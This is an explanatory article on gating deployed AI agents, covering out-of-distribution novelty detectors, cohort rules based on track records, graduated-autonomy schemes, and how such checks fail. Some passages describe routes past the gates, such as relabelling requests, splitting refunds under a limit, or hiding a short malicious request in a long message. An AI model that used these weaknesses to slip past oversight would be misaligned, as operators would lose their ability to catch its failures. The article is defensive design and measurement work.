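# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed AI agents: novelty detectors and cohort rules

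## What makes a task unfamiliar to a deployed agent

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs unlike the data developers used to train or test a system. In-distribution (ID) inputs follow the same distribution as that data, meaning that the same kinds of input occur about as often. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on examples similar to its training data, so the result applies to new inputs only to the extent that they resemble those examples. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, gives the example of a model trained to classify English restaurant reviews as positive or negative that then receives a text in Hungarian. A prudent developer adds a second system to recognise and reject such inputs.

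The consequences are more serious for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by acting, for example by calling tools, editing files or operating a screen. Most agents today run on a large language model, a network that learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Suppose a company's support agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, nearly all of them refunds, address changes and questions about accounts. One day, a customer asks for a refund in Hungarian, which no customer has used before. Another asks, in English, to move a delivery to the following week, which the agent can do only through a courier-booking tool that the company connected a few days ago. The company's testers tried the tool on a handful of cases, but no customer has needed it until now.

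The gate is the step, before or during a task, that either lets the agent proceed alone or escalates the task, which means handing it to a person or a stronger system for review or completion. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and researchers, ties the need for such checks to the stakes of an action and how easily someone can undo it. Its examples of irreversible actions are starting financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. By that list, the support agent routinely takes irreversible actions, since a refund moves money, an address change overwrites a record, and every answer is a message to a customer. Partnership on AI also warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who run it or let critical failures through.

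Ideally, an agent would stop on its own when a task is unfamiliar. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents act on made-up information, the right response to a workplace question outside the agent's scope is to admit the limit, ask the user for clarification or stop. Operators use a gate because they cannot count on the agent to do this.

### Unfamiliar compared with what

A task is unfamiliar only relative to a reference set, the past tasks against which the gate compares it. For a simple image classifier, the obvious reference set is the labelled pictures it learned from. An agent built on a language model has at least four candidates: the bulk text the model first learned from (pretraining data), the data its developers later used to teach it to follow instructions and prefer some answers over others (post-training data), the operator's own tests, and the operator's deployment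 log.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, make the point formally for the training stages. Each stage *k* has its own distribution, and one way for an input *x* to be OOD with respect to that stage is for its probability there to fall below a threshold, p_k(x) < τ_k. The same input can clear one threshold and fail another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining and new to the later stage of instruction-following examples. If the model then fails, it fails at following the instruction and not for lack of knowledge, and the remedy differs accordingly. Extending the idea to the operator's own data gives the two odd requests a different status in almost every row:

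| Candidate reference set | Can the operator inspect it? | Refund request in Hungarian | Delivery change with the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Rarely | Probably familiar, since web text includes Hungarian | Familiar as a request; the tool itself probably new |
| Post-training data | Rarely | Unclear | Tool use in general familiar; this tool probably new |
| Operator's tests | Yes | New | Familiar from a handful of cases |
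| Deployment log | Yes | New | New |

Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable when a representative sample of it is available, partially observable when only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable when no sample is available. Pretraining data often falls into the last two classes, especially for proprietary models, so a detector that needs training samples lacks the data it needs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in testing, where nobody outside the developer can be sure that an existing test set was not in the training data. Their definition of OOD detection offers a way around this, because it covers departures from the "expected operational domain" as well as from the training distribution.

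Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that web-scale training has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs for the underlying model. An operator can still describe the domain of a deployed agent, and the boundary of a support agent's job, for example, is much easier to draw. Their gate decides whether a request falls inside the agent's scope, using only examples of in-scope requests as the reference.

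For most operators, then, the usable reference set is the deployment log plus the tests. The log contains whatever customers sent, including strange requests that nobody noticed at the time, and RBC Borealis ranks detection without a clean set of ordinary examples as arguably the hardest version of the problem. The log also records which tasks came up, but not whether the agent did them well.

### A new surface or a new kind of task

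The two requests are examples of different kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct output, P(Y|X), stays the same. The Hungarian refund is an example if the company's refund rules are the same for Hungarian customers. A semantic shift introduces a category that the reference set does not contain. The delivery change is an example because the agent has never done one for a customer, even though the message looks like the others in the queue.

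A gate that looks at one input at a time can miss two further kinds of shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes but each kind of input looks the same as before, and concept shift, where the correct answer to the same input changes. A product recall that doubles the number of refund requests causes a label shift, though no single request looks strange. A concept shift occurs if the company shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the agent's instructions. The agent then gets some requests wrong, even though they read exactly like last month's.

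The vocabulary varies between papers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift in terms of the relation between input and target, which is closer to what Yang and colleagues call concept shift. A reader who meets the term in a product description or a paper needs its definition to know which meaning is intended.

Researchers and operators also use detection for different purposes. Much of the research aims only to detect semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), which concerns image classifiers, counts an input with only a covariate shift as ID because the classifier should be able to handle it. The company can't assume this of its agent, since nobody has checked whether it can handle Hungarian. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts separately and gives a use for detecting each. A semantic shift detector would help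 when a vision system meets its first bicycle, and a covariate shift detector would help when the system starts working at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop. The support desk has reason to want both detectors.

Detectors also don't reliably find the kind of shift they were designed to find. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) showed in image experiments that leading methods relied heavily on covariate shift, although they were meant to detect semantic shift. They did well when the OOD images also looked different, but much worse when familiar classes appeared in an altered style. If the same holds for text, a detector at the support desk could flag the Hungarian refund, which the agent may handle well, and miss the delivery change because it is in ordinary English.

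This is also why researchers separate near OOD from far OOD. Shaheen and Mendelson call a request near OOD when it shares the style of in-scope requests and differs only in meaning, and far OOD when both meaning and domain differ. In their tests, a near case might come from another topic in the same news collection, and a far case might be a film review compared with newsgroup posts. The delivery change request is near OOD, while a supplier's customs form in Hungarian that lands in the support queue by mistake is far OOD. The Hungarian refund request is neither, because its meaning isn't new. Near cases were substantially harder for their detector, and a support desk should expect more of them than far cases, because customers who want something new tend to write the way they always have.

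### New, likely to fail, or unsafe

So far, the gate has tested only whether a task is new. An operator usually cares more about whether the agent will fail at the task and whether its behaviour is unsafe. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes novelty from failure for image models, contrasting "new-class detection", the field's classical aim, with "failure detection", a more recent one.

The support desk example shows that a task can be unfamiliar, mishandled or unsafe independently of the other two. If the model reads Hungarian well, the Hungarian refund is benign novelty, meaning an unfamiliar task that the agent handles correctly. Refund requests after the policy change are familiar, but the agent gets some of them wrong. A fraudster with a plausible story might also ask for an address change on somebody else's account. This is a familiar kind of request and the agent carries it out smoothly,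 but the customer's parcel then goes to the wrong address. A guard model is meant to catch such cases. It is a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation or an action is unsafe.

Each question also requires different data. Judging novelty requires only past tasks, predicting failure requires past tasks with checked outcomes, and recognising unsafe behaviour requires examples of it. Novelty detection is therefore the easiest to set up. According to RBC Borealis, it makes most sense when atypical events are rare, varied and unknown in detail until they occur. With plenty of labelled examples, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning.

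For the operator, a false alarm is a flagged task that the agent would have handled acceptably, and a miss is an unflagged task that goes wrong. A detector could correctly judge whether each task is novel and still make both errors, by escalating the Hungarian refund and passing the refunds that break the new policy.

### Counting the errors

To measure a gate, someone runs it on tasks whose correct treatment is already known. Suppose the company collects 100 familiar tasks and 100 unfamiliar ones, and decides for this test that every unfamiliar task should be flagged and every familiar one should pass. The detector gives each task a novelty score and flags those above a threshold. The results, with invented numbers, might be:

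| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar tasks (should be flagged) | 70 | 30 |
| 100 familiar tasks (should pass) | 5 | 95 |

Recall is the share of cases the gate flags out of all those it should flag, here 70 per cent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share it flags out of all those it should let pass, here 5 per cent. Both figures depend on which cases the tester decided the gate should flag. If the company had asked for a flag on every task the agent would get wrong, the same flags on the same tasks would give different figures.

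These figures also depend on the threshold. If it is lowered until the detector catches 95 of the unfamiliar tasks, the detector might also flag 40 of the familiar ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD case scores as more novel than a random ID case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The area is about 0.89 if straight lines connect the two settings just described and the endpoints where the detector flags nothing or everything. However, an operator runs the gate at one threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee a good result at that threshold.

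Papers therefore often also report "FPR at 95%" or "FPR95", the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate (the share of positive cases that the detector classes as positive) is 95 per cent. Many papers treat ID inputs as the positive class, although an operator will naturally take the positive cases to be the ones that deserve a flag. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) follows this convention, so a false positive in that paper is an OOD image that the detector accepts as familiar. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the same convention.

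The invented detector shows what is at stake:

| Positive class | What the threshold holds at 95% | Reported "FPR at 95%" | What the figure means to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Familiar tasks that pass | 30% | Unfamiliar tasks that slip through |
| OOD | Unfamiliar tasks that the gate flags | 40% | Familiar tasks that the gate flags |

If in-distribution (ID) tasks are the positive class, the threshold is set so that the detector flags 5 per cent of familiar tasks, which is about 50 flags a day on 1,000 mostly familiar tasks. The published figure is then the share of unfamiliar tasks that the detector fails to flag, or one minus recall. An operator would call the 30 unflagged tasks misses, at least where the agent goes on to get them wrong. If out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks are the positive class, recall is fixed and the published figure is the share of familiar tasks flagged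 unnecessarily.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between treating ID and OOD as the positive class without saying so. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR at 95% as the proportion of OOD samples that a model wrongly takes for ID, then describes it as showing a "propensity for false alarms", although to an operator a false alarm is an ID sample flagged as OOD. AUROC does not depend on which class is positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the probability it measures unchanged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common summary, does depend on it, because precision is the share of cases classed as positive that really are positive. Before comparing two detectors on "FPR at 95%", an operator has to find out which class each paper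 held at 95 per cent.

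## Rules that group tasks into cohorts and gate by track record

A gate can work without a novelty score. An agent's log usually shows each task's type, the tool and application the agent used, the language of the request and the customer who sent it. Tasks that share such attributes form a cohort. A cohort rule is a fixed rule that compares the agent's record on earlier tasks in a new task's cohort with a set standard, and passes or escalates the new task accordingly. The log doesn't show whether the agent succeeded, so reviewers have to check its work and mark each run as a success or a failure.

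### The rule step by step

1. Choose the attributes. A program must be able to read them before the agent acts, and they should plausibly affect whether the agent succeeds.
2. Assign each new task to the cohort that has the same value on every attribute.
3. Escalate the task if its cohort has never come up before or has fewer checked runs than a set minimum.
4. Otherwise, pass the task if the cohort's record meets the bar, meaning that the failure rate is very probably below what the operator can accept. If not, escalate it.
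5. Demote a cohort after failures, so that its tasks go to a person again until it has built up a new record.
6. Reset the records when the model, the prompt or the tools change, because runs by the old version say little about the new one.

A cohort can only get past step 3 if escalated tasks still produce evidence. When a person takes over a task completely, nobody learns whether the agent would have done it correctly. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a way to avoid this in claims processing. At first the agent drafts every decision and a person approves it, and at the highest level of autonomy the agent decides alone on "scoped case types with proven accuracy". AWS also sells a security agent, Continuum, which starts in a supervised "learn mode" before it may act alone, according to GeekWire. In both arrangements, the supervised work can serve as checked runs.

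Suppose the support company from the first section uses task type, tool and language as its attributes, and passes a cohort after 299 checked runs without a failure. With invented counts, its records might look like this:

| Cohort | Checked runs | Failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, payments tool, English | 420 | 0 | Pass |
| Address change, customer database, English | 299 | 0 | Pass |
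| Account question, customer database, English | 140 | 0 | Escalate: too few runs |
| Delivery change, courier tool, English | 5, all in testing | 0 | Escalate: too few runs |
| Refund, payments tool, Hungarian | 0 | – | Escalate: unseen |

The gate escalates both odd requests. Escalating the delivery change is sensible, but escalating the Hungarian refund is a false alarm if the model reads Hungarian well. The gate also escalates account questions, which are familiar, because nobody has checked enough of them yet.

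Now suppose a reviewer finds that the agent refunded the wrong order for an English-speaking customer. If one failure triggers demotion and this cohort makes up 600 of the 1,000 daily tasks, reviewers have 600 extra tasks the next day. At that volume, even an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds would fail about every two days. Instant demotion therefore suits small cohorts and severe failures. For a large cohort, the company would do better to demote when there are more recent failures than its accepted failure rate would plausibly produce.

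Step 6 also depends on somebody noticing a change. When the refund window changes and nobody updates the prompt, nothing triggers a reset, and the agent's errors don't appear in its record until a reviewer who knows the new policy checks a refund.

### What a clean record proves

If the agent fails with probability p on each run in a cohort, independently of the other runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

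| Clean checked runs per cohort | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Reviews needed for 40 cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 11,960 |

If an agent failed more than 1 per cent of the time, the chance of it completing 299 runs without a failure would be less than 5 per cent. A clean record of that length therefore supports 1 per cent as an upper bound on the failure rate, not as an estimate of it. By the same standard, 30 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

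At five minutes per review, 11,960 reviews take about 1,000 hours, and the company might have to start again if it changes the model. A rare cohort that receives two tasks a week needs almost three years to reach 299 tasks, and most companies will have changed the model, the prompt or the tools long before then.

The standard also rejects many good cohorts. If the agent fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, half the rate the company accepts, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. The company can give good cohorts a better chance of passing by checking more runs. One failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, supports the same 1 per cent limit. With 628 runs, the agent that fails in 0.5 per cent of them has a 39 per cent chance of passing. The company has to choose a plan before it starts. If it begins with 299 runs and extends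 the trial whenever a failure appears, a bad cohort gets several chances to pass and the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that reviewers catch every failure. A hundred refunds for the same faulty kettle are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. If reviewers overlook a third of the failures, 299 apparently clean runs only show that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent.

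### Why a streak is weak evidence

Operators may prefer a simpler rule that promotes a cohort after a streak of successes, such as 30 in a row. If the agent fails 10 per cent of the time in a cohort, that cohort has a 4.2 per cent chance (0.9^30) of passing a single trial of 30 runs. With 40 such cohorts, one or two would pass by chance on average.

The problem gets much worse if a failure only restarts the count, because the cohort then has unlimited attempts. The average number of tasks until the first streak of r successes is (s^(−r) − 1)/(1 − s), where s is the probability of success on each task. For s = 0.9 and r = 30, this is about 226 tasks. A cohort with 50 tasks a day would be promoted in less than five days on average, after about 23 failures. Anyone who looked at all 226 runs would see that the agent fails about one time in ten, but the streak rule counts only the last 30.

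Requiring a longer streak helps a great deal. If a rule requires 299 successes in a row, a cohort that fails 2 per cent of the time needs about 21,000 tasks on average to be promoted, and one that fails 10 per cent of the time will in practice never be promoted. Still, a rule that restarts the count after each failure will eventually promote any cohort with a realistic chance of completing the streak, so it is better to base the decision on the full record since the last reset.

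### How finely to divide the tasks

Cohorts that are too broad can hide a group of tasks that the agent does badly. Suppose the company ignores language and puts all refunds in one cohort, and 1 per cent of them are in Hungarian. The agent fails on 20 per cent of the Hungarian refunds but only 0.2 per cent of the others. The overall failure rate is then about 0.4 per cent, well below the bar. A sample of 299 refunds would contain about three in Hungarian, and there is an even chance that the agent gets all three right. The cohort can therefore legitimately qualify despite the high failure rate on Hungarian refunds.

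Cohorts can also be too narrow to collect enough runs for review. Eight task types, five tools, four languages and three classes of customer make 480 possible combinations. Checking 299 runs in each would take 143,520 reviews, or every task the company receives for 143 days, even if tasks were spread evenly. In practice, a few combinations would reach 299 runs within days and most would stay almost empty, so tasks in those would always go to a person.

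A sensible starting point is to split a cohort only where there is some reason to expect a different failure rate. A different tool is usually such a reason, because it gives the agent new ways to fail, but a different customer postcode usually isn't. Operators can then use reviewers' notes to find further splits, such as separating out gift card refunds if they make up most of the failed refunds.

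Estimates for a cohort with few runs can also draw on data from a broader cohort. A common statistical method adds k imaginary runs to the small cohort and assumes they fail at the broader cohort's rate, b. With f failures in n actual runs, the estimated failure rate becomes (f + kb)/(n + k). Suppose refunds in general fail 1 per cent of the time, k is 50, and the agent has failed once in 10 Hungarian refunds. The estimate is 2.5 per cent rather than the raw 10 per cent. If the agent has failed 20 times in 200, the estimate is 8.2 per cent, because the 200 actual runs outweigh the 50 imaginary ones.

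The right value of k depends on how much failure rates have differed between the narrower groups. A large k is reasonable if refunds in different languages have had very similar failure rates, but k should be small if those rates have varied widely.

Borrowing can also defeat the purpose of the gate. After 10 clean Hungarian refunds, the same formula gives an estimated failure rate of 0.8 per cent, which looks low enough to pass. But on their own, 10 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The low estimate comes almost entirely from refunds in other languages, and the company doesn't know whether those resemble the Hungarian ones. The gate therefore still needs to require a minimum number of checked runs within the cohort itself.

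### Learning the boundary from approvals

A more elaborate form of borrowing uses no fixed cohorts. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a gate that learns from a supervisor's decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions. The gate describes each proposed action by its tool, arguments, target and context, such as the code repository and the task. A hidden function f(x) represents how acceptable the supervisor finds action x, and the probability of approval is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

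The gate estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar values and uncertainty grows with distance from past examples. Similarity is the product of three parts, one each for the action, the context and the time, and the time part makes recent decisions count for more than old ones. The gate allows an action if the predicted probability of approval is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a lower threshold, and refers it to the supervisor if the probability is in between. Permission to write a file in one folder raises the predicted probability of approval for writing to a neighbouring folder, and a refusal to let the agent delete a database table lowers it for commands that empty one. A new tool has no history, so the gate refers it to the supervisor by default, much as step 3 does.

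Ou tested this with a simulated supervisor, 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity and seven contexts. Each run contained 1,500 decisions, and the supervisor's tolerance changed abruptly halfway through. In the validation phase, the gate decided 68 per cent of actions automatically, and 97.3 per cent of those decisions were right. A comparison version that learned about each tool separately decided every action automatically and was right 69 per cent of the time. On a file-writing action that had never come up for approval, the gate was right 98.7 per cent of the time. The comparison version was right 66.7 per cent of the time, and its results varied widely between runs.

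These results support sharing evidence between similar tasks, but they are weaker evidence about cohort rules. The separate learner never queried the supervisor in the validation phase, whereas a cohort rule would have escalated any case with too little evidence. The two versions wrongly allowed actions at about the same rate, between 2 and 3 per cent, so nearly all of the separate learner's additional errors were needlessly blocked actions.

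The gate also reduced the number of human decisions only moderately, to 508 from the 940 needed under a policy of always asking. It still referred roughly a third of actions to a human, above Ou's target of 10 to 15 per cent.

In Ou's simulation, asking only about uncertain actions led to slightly lower accuracy than asking the same number of questions about random ones (76.5 per cent against 78.4 per cent), although Ou had expected it to be the most efficient way to learn. Once the gate reached high confidence about some kind of action, the questions about it stopped, so the gate could not detect changes in the supervisor's tolerance. A cohort that has qualified has the same problem unless somebody keeps auditing a sample of the tasks that pass.

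Approvals also provide different evidence from checked outcomes. A supervisor who approves a refund in advance judges that it looks acceptable, and may not find out that it went to the wrong customer. A gate trained on a hurried supervisor's approvals will learn to allow whatever the supervisor approves without careful review.

### Precedents in driving and on agent platforms

Automated driving has long used a similar idea. Engineers define each system's operational design domain, the conditions they designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A system built for motorways in dry weather should hand back control or bring the car to a safe stop when heavy rain starts. The domain works much like a list of cohorts in which the system may act alone.

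A car's manufacturer sets its driving domain through design and testing before the car is on the road, while a cohort rule extends an agent's domain as checked runs accumulate. A map, a clock or a sensor can establish most of the limits of a driving domain, but the type of a customer's request is a matter of interpretation, so its label can be wrong in more ways.

Agent platforms usually call this idea tiered or graduated autonomy. Some schemes set the tier by an action's possible consequences. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises letting low-risk, reversible actions run, notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. The blog tianpan.co (2026) gives a customer-service example in which the agent approves refunds under $50 on its own, needs confirmation above $200, and always escalates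 disputes. Neither scheme depends on how often the agent has been right. Both limit the damage from a single mistake, so they complement rules based on track record. A company could reasonably require a better record where the stakes are higher.

Other schemes do use the agent's track record. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes autonomy tiers for each skill, and an agent moves up a tier only when evidence justifies it. This is close to a cohort rule with one cohort per skill.

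AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes the mechanics in more detail, but its method scores the agent as a whole. The score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average over the last 50 actions of accuracy (25 per cent), safety, consistency and compliance (20 per cent each) and efficiency (15 per cent).

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
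| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with audits afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1. It moves up only if its score stays at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window, and it is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a set floor. Whenever someone changes the prompt, the configuration or the tool definitions, the new version has to pass a set of test cases before release. Some of these cases try to trick it into leaking data. Running the tests takes less work than collecting a new live record for every cohort, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

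AWS presents this as a design for its customers and gives no figures on whether it prevents failures. The threshold for full autonomy looks lenient. If accuracy means the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent with perfect marks for everything else reaches the required 96 points with an accuracy of only 84 per cent. The window is also short, since 50 independently checked actions without a failure would still leave an upper limit of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate.

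The single score matters even more when the gate is meant to guard against unfamiliar tasks. At the support desk, 50 consecutive actions might well include refunds and address changes but no delivery changes. The agent could then reach T4 and have full use of a courier tool it had never used for a customer.

### When labels are wrong or missing

A cohort rule depends on the labels that assign tasks to cohorts. Radiology offers unusually good evidence on how reliable such labels are, because an expert can check a label by looking at the image. Medical images usually come in the DICOM format, whose header has fields for information such as the body part. A hospital that wanted to send each image to the right AI system would naturally start with those fields.

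In *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002) examined images from four scanners at Aachen University Hospital and found that only one filled in the body-part field. False entries put 90 of 580 images (15.5 per cent) in the wrong category, and a second check a year later found an error rate of 15.3 per cent.

Each scanner has preset protocols that control the imaging and also fill in the body-part label. The labels were wrong mainly because staff often used a protocol meant for another body part to get a better picture and didn't correct the label. These errors are systematic, so collecting more images doesn't average them out. A support desk would have the same problem if its staff reused a refund template for complaints because the layout was convenient.

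The 15 per cent figure comes from one hospital with scanners built in the 1990s, and later studies of other images and fields found lower rates. *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label* (Li, 2025) found that 1.87 per cent of about 2.5 million images were side views labelled as front-to-back views. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) found that a text field describing the image series would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9 per cent of the cases where it gave a view.

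Langer, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Radiograph Anatomical Region Classification*, trained a model to recognise 14 body regions and asked a radiologist to re-examine the 328 test images on which the model and the hospital's records disagreed. The records were wrong for 116 of them, which is 35 per cent of the disagreements and 1.2 per cent of all 9,746 test images. The records' true error rate could be higher, since the radiologist did not recheck the images on which the model and the records agreed, and the model had learned from the same imperfect records.

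If the support desk passes 600 tasks a day as refunds, a label error rate of 1.9 per cent means about 11 of them are something else. At 15.5 per cent, it would be 93. Those tasks go through based on the track record for refunds, which are a different kind of work. Wrong labels also distort the track record unless reviewers correct them when checking outcomes.

Missing labels are more common. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (Iancu, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) processed more than 150,000 studies from a hospital in Erlangen and found no body part recorded for 24 per cent of the image series that came directly from scanners. Angiography, the imaging of blood vessels, had no body-part entries at all, mainly because of limitations in the system. A gate can safely handle a missing label by treating the cohort as unseen, but here that would mean escalating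 every angiogram indefinitely.

Inconsistent names cause a subtler problem by splitting one cohort's track record into several. In *Standardizing DICOM annotation*, Cheng, Fabel and colleagues (2025) found 116 different body-part entries in X-rays from University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein, which a radiologist reduced to 36 standard codes. Another 13 per cent of the images had no entry. If the same body part appears under three names, a cohort rule keeps three separate records for it, and each may stay below the minimum number of runs.

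A single label can also be correct but incomplete. Raffy, Pambrun and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Body Region Classification of MRI and CT Examinations*, note that scan labels often give only the main body region, even when the scan covers several. Similarly, if a customer asks for a refund and mentions a new address at the end of the message, the label "refund" would miss the address change.

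As a simple safeguard, a gate can compare a task's fields with one another and escalate the task if they contradict. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a header whose body-part field says brain while its procedure field says abdomen, which can happen when busy staff leave preset values in place.

Another safeguard is to have a model label each task independently and pass the task only if that label matches the existing one. When Cheng and colleagues searched their collection for breast images, the headers returned 169 images and their image model returned 167. The 165 images that both returned were all correct and included 98.7 per cent of the breast images. Breast images are easy to recognise, though, and the same model did much worse on several other categories. At a support desk, a classifier could read the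 customer's message and check the category in the ticket.

### When the labels are correct

A cohort rule can fail even if every label is accurate. Suppose the company has by now checked many Hungarian refunds and English delivery changes, and a customer asks for a delivery change in Hungarian. The language and the tool are familiar, but the combination is new. The rule will escalate the request if it treats each full combination as a cohort, but will let it pass if it checks each attribute separately, which companies may prefer in order to avoid hundreds of tiny cohorts.

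Combinations can also arise within a task. The agent may have a clean record on address changes and on replacement orders, but a request for both in immediate succession is also what a thief would send after breaking into someone's account. Unless the attributes include the sequence of actions, the gate will treat the request as two ordinary tasks.

Some tasks are new in a way that no recorded attribute captures. Of the 328 images that the radiologist re-examined for Langer and colleagues, 36 belonged to none of the 14 body regions, although each was labelled as one of them. A cohort rule would have treated them as routine. The support desk might have the same problem when a customer asks for a refund on a product bought with both loyalty points and a gift card. The task is recorded as a refund in English that uses the payments tool, so the rule lets it through based on the record of several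 hundred simpler refunds. Adding the payment method as an attribute would catch the next such case, but only after someone had noticed the first.

Finally, people may choose the label that gets them past the gate. If customers pick a category from a menu and one category gets an instant answer, some will pick it even when it doesn't fit their request. Similarly, if a rule lets the agent approve refunds below $50, a customer who wants $200 can ask for five refunds of $40. A cohort's track record offers little protection against this, because it comes from customers who had no reason to mislabel their requests.

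The company can make this harder by taking attributes from the agent's proposed action instead of the customer's description. The payments tool receives the actual amount and account number, so the gate can add up each customer's refunds and apply the limit to the total. This prevents customers from getting around the limit on refund size, but they can still give a false reason, since the company often has to take a claim like "the parcel never arrived" on trust.

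## How novelty detectors score a single input

A novelty detector uses the customer's message instead of the ticket's recorded fields. If the message mentions how the customer paid, the detector might therefore flag the refund that the cohort rule let through, which was for a product bought with loyalty points and a gift card.

Detectors differ mainly in what they use to compute the novelty score. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of internal values, called activations. The last layer's activations determine a probability for every token that could come next. Some detectors use these probabilities and others use the activations. A few need only the text that the model writes.

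### Confidence in an answer

Researchers designed the simplest scores for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Suppose the support company has a small model that sorts messages into refunds, address changes and account questions. The model computes a raw number z_i, called a logit, for each category i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). A detector can then use any of these scores:

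- One minus the maximum softmax probability, 1 − max p_i, which is high when no category clearly wins.
- Entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely.
- Energy, −log Σ e^(z_i), which is high when all the logits are low.

The model has to put the delivery change into one of the three categories, and it may confidently choose "address change". If the logits are 8, 2 and 1 for an ordinary address change and 2, −4 and −5 for the delivery change, the top category gets 99.7 per cent in both cases, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Neither the maximum probability nor the entropy separates the two messages. The energy does, at about −8 for the ordinary message and −2 for the delivery change. But ordinary training doesn't force the logits to be low for unfamiliar messages, and energy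 misses those with high logits.

Confidence can also be low for harmless reasons when an agent writes free text. "Your refund is on its way" and "We've issued your refund" are equally good openings, so the model splits its probability between them and has low confidence even though it does the task well.

### Perplexity and the likelihood ratio

Perplexity measures how predictable a whole text is to a language model. The loss on a token is −log p(x_t | x_<t), where x_<t stands for all the tokens before it, and it is low when the model gave that token a high probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss over all T tokens:

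perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t))

Averaging the loss over a whole message can hide a short anomaly. Suppose a message has 190 ordinary tokens with a loss of 1 each, and 10 tokens with a loss of 6 each that ask the agent to send the parcel to a stranger's address. The mean loss is (190 × 1 + 10 × 6)/200 = 1.25, compared with 1 for an entirely ordinary message, and the perplexity rises only from 2.7 to 3.5. If ordinary messages vary by that much, the detector misses the request. In a message of 2,000 tokens, the same 10 would raise the mean to just 1.025. The company could instead score every stretch of 10 tokens and keep the highest result, which would be 6 here. But order numbers and unusual surnames also have high losses, so this would produce more false alarms.

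Perplexity can even be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and used the perplexity of its summaries to detect articles from elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.909 for Reddit stories but 0.424, worse than chance, for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A model can write a stock phrase like that with great confidence, which may partly explain the result.

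A text's total likelihood, if not divided by its length, favours short texts because it is a product of probabilities and shrinks with every token. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used long newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC for likelihood alone was 0.008, meaning that the film reviews nearly always scored as more familiar.

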